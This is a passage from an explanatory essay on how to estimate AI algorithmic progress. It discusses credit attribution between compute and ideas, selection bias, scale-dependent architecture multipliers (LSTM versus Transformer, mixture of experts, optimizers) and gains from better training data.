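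They also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, more parameters and data get 81% of the credit, and ideas for using them better get 19%. The first method gave 58% and 42%. The periods differ a little, but the results differ mainly because Shapley values divide up the improvement in prediction, while the first method divides up the growth in effective compute.

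### What is ten times the compute worth?

Suppose the best score on some test rises by 10 points a year while training compute grows fourfold. How much ideas contributed to that rise depends on how many points the old recipe would have gained from the extra compute.

If ten times the compute adds 10 points, the old recipe would have needed ten times the compute to match the year's 10-point gain. Compute grew fourfold, so ideas contributed the remaining factor of 2.5. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the old recipe would have needed a hundred times the compute, and ideas contributed a factor of 25.

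| Points gained from ten times the compute | Compute the old recipe would need for 10 points | Multiplier credited to ideas | Points credited to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 | 4 times | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 times | 2.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 100 times | 25 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 times | 2,500 | 1.5 |

If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 5 points instead of 10, the multiplier becomes ten times larger. Ideas then have to explain 7 points instead of 4, and each of those points is equivalent to twice as many tenfold increases in compute.

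If every year's models used exactly four times as much compute as the previous year's, the record would fit every row of the table equally well, because no statistical method could separate the effect of compute from the effect of release year. Real records are more informative because companies release large and small models in the same year. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and better algorithms have tended to arrive together, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

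### Companies choose how much compute to use

Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes a problem with comparing large and small models from the same year. Some developers have better methods than others on any given date, but the formula with steady growth in t implies that their methods are equally good. Developers also decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

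This could bias the answer in either direction. Perhaps the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets, since good engineering helps with both. The fit would then attribute to data some of the gains that came from methods, and underestimate progress. Or perhaps a company with excellent methods can beat its competitors without much data, so it doesn't collect more. Data would then look less useful than it is, and the fit would overestimate progress. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

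To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill simulated models using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

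There is also a hint of this in the real data. Controlled experiments, in which researchers keep the method fixed and vary the amount of data, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' historical fit gives 0.04. Whitfill tentatively concludes that the historical fit overstates the growth rate h by a factor of about nine. If β is 0.37 and nothing else changes, h falls from 0.9 to about 0.1. Better methods would then make data worth 10% more each year instead of 2.5 times as much, and effective data would take seven years to double instead of nine months.

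The gap probably has other causes besides selection. The experiments used a formula with an irreducible loss, which Ho and colleagues' preferred version leaves out. But they found similar exponents when they included it, and they suspect that the range of models explains the gap. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4e17 and 1e22 FLOP, and within that range steep and shallow curves look much alike. Whitfill also says the two results could differ for many reasons. The ninefold correction is too rough to use as a new estimate, but it shows how much of the old one depends on a single exponent.

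As a remedy, Whitfill suggests running experiments or looking for an event that changed how much compute companies had without changing the quality of their methods. The imaginary chip shortage would be such an event.

### Models that share a recipe

Another way to find the value of compute is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with Meta's Llama models. They first had to put models on a common scale, since most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. GPT-4's capability number was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

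They then assumed that

capability = k·log(compute) + b

where the logarithm is the natural one, k is the value of compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The Llama models give k, which they averaged over three generations to get 0.168. With that k, the b of frontier models rose by 0.297 a year. An increase of 0.297 in b is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

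The three generations give different estimates, though. Ten times the compute added 0.46 units of capability for Llama 2, 0.41 for the first Llama and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. The corresponding rates of progress are 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50. This is the same problem as in the table above, but with real models. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Each generation contains only four models. It's also unclear why the effect of compute measured on Meta's recipes should apply to models from OpenAI or Google.

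The method also assumes that k never changes. Under this assumption, new recipes can move the line up but can't make it steeper, so the same yearly rate applies at every amount of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues state this assumption and say they had too little data to test it.

### Estimates from 2026

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences between companies. They analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their regression includes a separate term for each of ten major developers and each of three periods. Progress shared by the whole field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so effective compute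 grew by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year from this shared progress.

The company terms account for lasting differences between companies, which answers only part of Whitfill's objection. Mertens and colleagues find that even after controlling for developer, date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th. If companies systematically give their better recipes more or less compute, the bias remains.

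Their main finding is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and estimated that training compute had risen nearly 5,000-fold. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which by the six-operations rule took about 8e23 FLOP, so a 5,000-fold increase would mean about 4e27 for GPT-4.5. That seems too high. Mertens and colleagues also find that GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. Overestimating GPT-4.5's compute would also make it look less efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which reviews the available data on AI research, warns that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

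Away from the frontier, the same data suggest almost the opposite. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold from January 2023. More compute can't explain this drop, since later models reached the same score with less. So the share of progress due to ideas depends on whether one tracks the best model each year or the smallest model that reaches a fixed score.

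Some of the highest estimates come from tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws a line, for each of a series of capability levels, through the models that successively reached that level with the least compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60 times a year, so the compute required halves every two months. One weakness is that each line begins with the first model to reach the level. If its developer used compute inefficiently, the models that follow will look like a breakthrough. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. As an annual rate, that is 5 to the power of 12, or about 240 million times a year.

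Anson Ho, lead author of both the eight-month estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. Including their error bars, the estimates ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho described Whitfill's criticism of the eight-month figure as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess, including post-training (the training that follows the initial training on text), was 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

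Ho still thinks "several times a year" is a reasonable summary, partly because different approaches all give fast rates and he doubts this is a coincidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both MIRI and the Rosetta Stone paper use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so an error in those would affect both. Some of the figures also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates give similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for training compute, the second is Amodei's guess about cost, and the third comes from the falling price of running a finished model.

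Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still used 3 times a year for the initial training, from Ho and colleagues, and 3.5 for all methods together. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The most important of the four concerns the cost of running models, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a given number of chips could support, so the pooled figure isn't a direct replacement for the training estimates. Tadepalli also found that existing sources disagreed more about the rate of efficiency progress than about any other input, with estimates differing by a factor of about ten.

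### Same compute, five years apart

The best evidence that ideas mattered comes from comparing two models directly, without a regression. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, according to Epoch AI. But it does much better on MMLU, the exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed. Training compute can't explain that difference, no matter how much a tenfold increase in compute would improve scores.

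The two models used that compute very differently. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3e23 FLOP. gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. OpenAI says only that it trained gpt-oss-20b on trillions of tokens, but matching GPT-3's compute would have taken about 15 trillion, 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

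Turning the difference in scores into a multiplier raises the earlier problem again, because we need to know how much compute it would have taken GPT-3's recipe to match the higher score. Epoch AI estimated this from how MMLU scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models, and got a multiplier of 2 to 5 per year, or about 30 to 3,000 over five years.

The comparison also counts only the compute used in each model's own training run. gpt-oss-20b can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes extra compute each time. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it made the training data, and if larger models wrote some of it, their compute is missing from the total. OpenAI also had far more chips for experiments in 2025 than in 2020, and may have needed them to find a training recipe this good.

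## Does an architecture's multiplier stay the same as compute grows?

Most estimates from past models assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute on a small model as on a large one. Researchers can test this by training an old and a new architecture at several sizes and comparing the slopes of their scaling curves. Gundlach and colleagues did this to find out which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for 2012 to 2023. In small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. At the compute of a large 2023 model, their curves imply a 3,360-fold gain, most of which comes from two changes that help more as compute grows.

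### Small gains, one at a time

They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and undid its improvements one by one, a procedure called ablation. They retuned the learning rate after each change, then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Improvement | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
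| AdamW, the standard optimizer, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the simple curve applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

None of these gains is large, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by undoing the changes to the activation function, rescaling, word-order encoding and schedule all at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain from Retro to modern was only 1.33. The same effect explains the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 for the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer.

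They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Fit matters for optimizers too. Adam, which AdamW refines, saves compute on Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

It's unclear how large the shortfall is, though. The 1.33 comes from comparing fitted scaling curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs, the gain from Retro to modern was 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

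For inventions they couldn't easily test, they took rough figures from other work: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 between what they could find in small models and Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

### Curves with different slopes

The missing factor could come from inventions that change the slope of the curve. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each architecture they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, and used the results to set the learning rate for the full runs. They then fitted these curves to the best loss at each amount of compute:

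modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(-0.093)

Retro Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9·C^(-0.089)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(-0.067)

The 95% intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001. Since the two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements between them as scale-independent. Training the modern Transformer with plain gradient descent also hardly changed its slope, but the LSTM's curve is clearly flatter.

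When two exponents differ, the multiplier depends on compute. Suppose the reference recipe has constants K and a, and the new one has K' and a'. They reach the same loss when

K·C^(-a) = K'·C'^(-a')

Solving for C' and dividing gives

C / C' = (K / K')^(1/a') · C^(1 - a/a')

If a equals a', the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant, as before. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows as a power of compute. This version holds the old recipe's compute C fixed. Holding the new recipe's compute C' fixed gives

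C / C' = (K / K')^(1/a) · C'^(a'/a - 1)

For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the multiplier grows as compute to the power of 0.28 in one version and 0.39 in the other, so each tenfold increase in compute makes it 1.9 or 2.4 times larger.

| Compute held fixed (FLOP) | Multiplier if the LSTM has this compute | Multiplier if the Transformer has this compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
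| 1e17 | 14 | 37 |
| 1e20 | 93 | 540 |
| 1.3e22 | 365 | 3,600 |

These multipliers are calculated from rounded published coefficients, and the rounding affects the results. At a loss of 5.3, the rounded coefficients give a multiplier of 6.8, while Gundlach and colleagues got 7.9 from the unrounded fits. The effect is larger at 1.3e22 FLOP, where the calculated multiplier is 3,600. The LSTM exponent, published as 0.067, could be anything from 0.0665 to 0.0675 before rounding. With the other constants unchanged, that range alone puts the multiplier anywhere between 2,300 and 5,600.

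The fitted curves also cross at about 9e12 FLOP, below which they predict that the LSTM would be the better architecture. The exact crossing point is unreliable because it is far below the compute for a full run of even the smallest model in the study, but it shows that the ranking of two architectures can depend on the compute budget.

### From 1e17 to 1.3e22 FLOP

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3e22 FLOP as the compute budget for 2023. At that scale, they attribute a factor of 352 to the change from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 to a better division of compute between parameters and data, and 2.6 to scale-independent improvements. The 2.6 is roughly the factor of 1.33 between the two Transformers multiplied by the factor of 2 for mixture of experts.

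The 3.7 comes from correcting some influential bad advice. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27. The Chinchilla paper later advised increasing both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, used it to find the loss of a model with Kaplan's proportions, and then calculated how much compute a well-proportioned model would need to reach the same loss.

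The multiplier from replacing Kaplan's rule with the Chinchilla formula grows with compute, because following Kaplan's rule means training larger and larger models on too little text. At 1.3e22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives one of about 6 billion parameters trained on about 370 billion tokens. The multiplier is almost exactly 1 at 1e19 FLOP, where the two rules happen to agree, and rises to 1.2 at 1e20, 3.7 at 1.3e22 and about 9 at 2e23.

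If everyone had divided compute well from the start, the Transformer would have been credited with the whole 1,309-fold gain that these two changes produce together. It is credited with only a 352-fold gain because people first scaled it badly. On a logarithmic scale, the 1,309-fold gain is 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain.

The total is equivalent to 2.1 times a year, somewhat slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in their own exponents could account for it. The 2025 version of their paper gave a total of 6,930 for the same years. Many commentaries still quote figures from that version, and Gundlach and colleagues' abstract at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML still gives 6,930. The 365 and 3,600 in the table above are close to Gundlach and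 colleagues' 352 and 3,360 only by coincidence, because they measure the modern Transformer against the LSTM without allowing for Kaplan's rule or mixture of experts.

Developers with little compute gained much less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain at 1e16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

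The LSTM runs stayed under 1e17 FLOP, so the 365 figure requires extrapolating their curve by five orders of magnitude. The 3,600 figure requires almost nine, because an LSTM would need about 4.7e25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3e22. Small errors in slope produce large errors over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the curve fixed at the loss measured at 1e16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that test is too harsh because it also changes the predicted loss of models they had trained.

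The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout these ranges, a finding that is much more robust than the figure of 3,360. The "scale-independent" part may also depend on scale. The modern and Retro exponents differ by only 0.004, but if that difference is real, the gain of 1.33 would roughly double by 1.3e22 FLOP.

### Sixty-three percent a year, or none

Suppose a company trains a new model every year with the same recipe, a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, and only increases the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute multiplier of these models would grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at 2 when measured against dense Transformers, in which every parameter acts on every token.

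In the fits above, the gap between the Transformer and LSTM curves widens as compute grows. If compute grows fourfold each year, the Transformer's multiplier over LSTMs grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 71% a year, without any change to the architecture.

The steady rates of progress in historical estimates therefore need not reflect a steady flow of new inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that an analyst who measures against an old reference could mistake one invention's growing advantage for such a flow. A rate of 63% a year relative to LSTMs is also compatible with no further progress over the models that companies train today. Measuring against a recent recipe would be better, but then the figures for different decades would no longer share a unit.

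### Mixture of experts

The 0% depends on the multiplier for mixture of experts being a constant 2. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2 from earlier comparisons and left a proper study to others. Two studies of how the gain changes with scale found multipliers that are larger than 2 and grow.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares mixture-of-experts models with dense ones at equal loss, using more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters trained at the Chinese company Ant Group. The multiplier depended mostly on the share of experts active for each token, and was larger when that share was smaller. It also grew with compute. For a design with about 3% of its experts active, the paper predicts a multiplier above 7 at 1e22 FLOP, and its coefficients imply that the multiplier increases by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

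They then tested the prediction at a larger scale by training a sparse model, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, with about a seventh of the compute. This is stronger evidence than the LSTM extrapolation, because they actually trained the old architecture with the larger amount of compute. But they compared only one pair of models, so the result confirms the multiplier's size at that scale better than its growth.

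*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) gives a multiplier of 20 at 1e20 FLOP and more than 40 beyond 1e25. This multiplier is higher but grows more slowly, by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute. The paper's models had at most 3.7 billion parameters and used only about one in 64 of them on each token, so the largest runs took roughly 5e19 FLOP by the six-operations rule. The figure for 1e25 is again an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude.

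Krajewski and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers found the opposite. A 2022 study trained models of every size on 130 billion tokens and concluded that dense models would eventually overtake mixtures of experts. Mixture-of-experts models benefit more from additional text, so a fixed amount holds them back as they grow. When Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of text grow with the model, and also let the size of each expert vary, the mixture-of-experts advantage widened. So the multiplier for the same idea can rise or fall with scale, depending on the other choices researchers make in designing and training the model.

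The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for these models as for dense networks when it counts only active parameters. In that theory, adding experts can mainly change the constants. Multipliers could still grow in practice, because developers can use smaller experts, or activate a smaller share of them, as their budgets grow.

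If compute grows fourfold a year, the growth rates from these two experimental studies come to about 9% and 15% a year. The imaginary company's models would therefore show some progress against dense Transformers, but far less than 63%.

### Optimizers, and the problem of tuning

Optimizers provide evidence in the other direction. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Many papers had reported that new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW.

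*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven carefully tuned optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that many earlier papers had compared new optimizers with a poorly tuned version of AdamW. Changing AdamW's learning rate alone could make it twice as fast, a gain as large as those typically claimed for new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times faster, and the speedup from Muon and SOAP shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

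These speedups are measured in training tokens, so they leave out the overhead of the matrix calculations, which can add up to about 10% to each step. That would cancel most of a 1.1x speedup. Wen and colleagues also found that the speedup fell with model size but rose with the amount of data per parameter. If so, even a multiplier that varies with compute is too simple, because the speedup also depends on whether a developer uses the extra compute for more parameters or more text.

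Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, think the advantage shrinks mostly because of tuning. The best learning rate changes as a model gets wider, in a way that depends on the optimizer. With a separate scaling rule for each optimizer, they got a speedup of about 1.4 times across models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the speedup quickly disappeared. They note that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to about a 40% change in compute, so even slightly wrong settings can cancel out a good optimizer's advantage.

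Later results fit a constant multiplier fairly well. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports almost identical exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, with multipliers of 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for the modified version. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) varies the amount of training text and reports that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon over most of the range. But in the same experiments, another optimizer, ADANA, started behind Muon and caught up as training got longer.

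The choice of optimizer may also change the slope. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a simplified model that has no attention and trains only its last layer, so it learns no features of its own. On data with statistics resembling those of natural language, the exponent with respect to model size was 0.31 for an optimizer similar to Muon and 0.16 for one similar to AdamW. They leave open whether the result carries over to language models.

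The dispute about optimizers also applies to the LSTM result. If a method's settings get worse as the model grows, its curve will look too flat, and its replacement's multiplier will seem to grow. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale LSTMs. They took most of the LSTM's settings from a strong 2017 recipe and tuned the learning rate for each size, but they acknowledge that thorough tuning at every scale might improve its slope. As a warning, they mention that experts long thought plain gradient descent was hopeless for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that closed most of the gap.

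They did check some obvious alternatives. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size and had a flatter curve. Dropout, a standard way of preventing overfitting in 2017, raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. Outside evidence is mixed. They cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers, and a 2022 study of translation that found little difference in how several architectures, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, improved with more data. The Transformer probably does scale better than the LSTM, but the exponent gap of 0.026 could easily be somewhat too large.

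### Who gets the credit?

Suppose the published fits are exactly right. In 1e16 FLOP, an LSTM and a Transformer differ by a factor of 15, and in 1.3e22 FLOP by 3,600. It's natural to ask whether the growth from 15 to 3,600 is due to the invention of the Transformer or to the extra compute. We can set out the four possible cases in effective compute, using the LSTM as the reference:

| | With 1e16 FLOP | With 1.3e22 FLOP |
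|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1e16 | 1.3e22 |
| Transformer | 1.5e17 | 4.7e25 |

Effective compute grows by 9.7 orders of magnitude from the top left to the bottom right, whether the architecture or the compute changes first. If the architecture changes first, the Transformer contributes 1.2 of these and compute contributes 8.5, so the idea accounts for 12% of the growth. If compute grows first, it contributes 6.1 and the Transformer contributes 3.6, so the idea accounts for 37%.

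Removing each cause in turn doesn't settle this, because the resulting shares add up to 125%. Without the Transformer, 3.6 of the 9.7 orders of magnitude would disappear, or 37%, and without the extra compute, 8.5 would, or 88%. Both figures are correct, but about 2.4 orders of magnitude need both causes and so are counted twice.

The same problem arises when a rectangle gets both wider and taller, because the new area includes a corner that neither change would have added alone. Shapley values split the corner equally between the two changes, which here gives the Transformer about 24%. That is a reasonable rule for sharing credit, but nothing about the rectangle makes it the right one.

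Following the actual order of events also gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on when researchers switched architectures. If they had switched to Transformers when their runs reached 1e19 FLOP, the idea would have contributed a factor of about 220. If they had switched earlier or later, they would have ended up with the same models, but the credit would be divided differently.

The size of the shared part depends on the unit. On the same fits, the Transformer lowers the loss by 0.56 nats compared with the LSTM at 1e16 FLOP and by 0.55 at 1.3e22. Measured in nats, the shared part is therefore close to zero, and the idea gets about 21% of the improvement whether it is counted before or after the added compute. This is partly luck, because the gap is larger at budgets in between. But it means that the multiplier grows from 15 to 3,600 largely because lowering the LSTM's loss by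 a given amount through compute alone takes a much larger increase in compute at the higher budget.

*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may be "driven by compute scaling rather than many incremental innovations". It presents good evidence that many incremental innovations were not the driver, but its compute explanation is incomplete. Extra compute made the Transformer's advantage larger, but the same compute spent on LSTMs would have produced none of that advantage.

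Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes hardware and algorithms as complements: each makes the other more valuable. That fits the table well. Josephson also argues that the most important ideas need a lot of compute to develop and validate, but this separate claim has weaker support. Josephson's team tested their ideas on a single model size, with 165 million parameters, and relied on a literature review to decide which ideas depend on compute. They report a result for only one compute-dependent idea, multi-query attention. It mainly saves memory, so its lack of effect on training loss is weak evidence about whether it helps only at large scale.

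In Forethought's more careful version of the argument, a scale-dependent idea becomes more obvious as experiments get larger, until even a badly built Transformer would easily beat a good LSTM. More compute would then make such ideas easier to find as well as more useful. Using the older figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that if compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months from 2017 to 2025, instead of every 7 months.

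But an idea that helps mainly at large scale can still have a measurable benefit at small scale. The Transformer was already about four to six times as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments, including the ones that revealed the difference in slope, in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. It helped that they already knew which two architectures to compare.

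## Can better data be counted as extra compute?

Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs and Transformers on the same text, so they could compare the models by loss. This comparison doesn't work when the improvement is in the text itself. A model trained only on weather reports soon has a very low loss on them because they are so repetitive, but that doesn't make it a good model.

Researchers can still calculate a compute multiplier for better data, but the result depends heavily on which test they choose and, if one model generated another's training text, on which model's compute they count.

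Each dataset has its own irreducible loss, so two models trained on different datasets can have equal losses without being equally capable. Researchers can test both models on a third text, but that favours the model whose training data is more like that text. Benchmarks have a similar problem, because training on text that resembles the questions raises the score. The two kinds of test can also disagree. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites 2025 work by Saada and others, which found that a common kind of quality filter may raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

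For the same reason, better data may explain little of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from losses on standard texts. Training on exam questions does little to help a model predict those texts.

### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026 Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, and a co-author, Han, published a small experiment that separates data from the rest of the training recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public dataset and one openly published "model recipe", meaning everything except the data. The model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in the optimizer, the encoding of word order, the activation function and much else. The datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, much like GPT-2's training data. UltraFineWeb's makers used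 a classifier to filter scrapes of the whole web for the text most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these with five budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP, trying several model sizes at each budget to find the best one. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 1e19 FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had a multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51 times a year, and the improvement in model recipes had a multiplier of 3.7, or 1.24 times a year.

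They also trained all 49 combinations once each with 3.16e18 FLOP. A fixed effect for the model recipe plus one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so the two kinds of improvement mostly didn't depend on each other. The joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is much less than the 44 times you get by multiplying the separate multipliers for the newest recipe and dataset (12.0 × 3.7). The effects on scores can add up even if the multipliers don't multiply, because converting a score into a multiplier also depends on the shape of the curve.

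This affects how the credit is divided. If the 12.0 and the 3.7 both start from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 92% of the 15-fold gain (on a logarithmic scale) when it improves first, but only 52% when it improves second.

The Pile, another of the datasets, shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. It scored much lower on OLMES than the older OpenWebText, so by that measure it was a step backwards. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings. Patel and Han suspect that little of this helps a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect very different data to help on coding benchmarks. The choice of measure also mattered for model recipes. At 1e19 FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 on OLMES but had a lower loss on held-out educational web text. The multipliers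 for the Pile and NeoX are rougher than the others because Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get them.

The Pile's main advantage over OpenWebText is its size, which hardly mattered at this scale. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A run with 1e19 FLOP then uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has 9 billion. The experiment stopped just before OpenWebText would have run out, so the 12.0 mostly measures the choice of text and not the amount.

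The 3.7 is probably less certain than the 12.0, because it depends on how well Patel and Han tuned each recipe. OLMo-2's developers had published the best learning rates for models of this size, but the two had to estimate them for the older recipes. Patel and Han also think model research matters less for efficiency than for making larger amounts of compute usable.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a rough comparison between the about $43,000 OpenAI spent training GPT-2 in 2019 and the $73 it takes nanochat, a recent open project, to match GPT-2 on a different set of benchmarks. It suggests splitting this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient code and 8 for better data. The factor of 8 for data is close to Patel and Han's 12.0, but it supports that estimate only weakly, because all four factors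 are guesses that had to multiply to 600.

### Teaching to the test

A year before Patel and Han's experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge predicted this kind of result in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge thinks a large part of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is really better data, and that data should have its own term. The main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3. According to Millidge, the two have practically identical architectures and training methods, but Qwen3 is so much better that matching it with Llama 2's data would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

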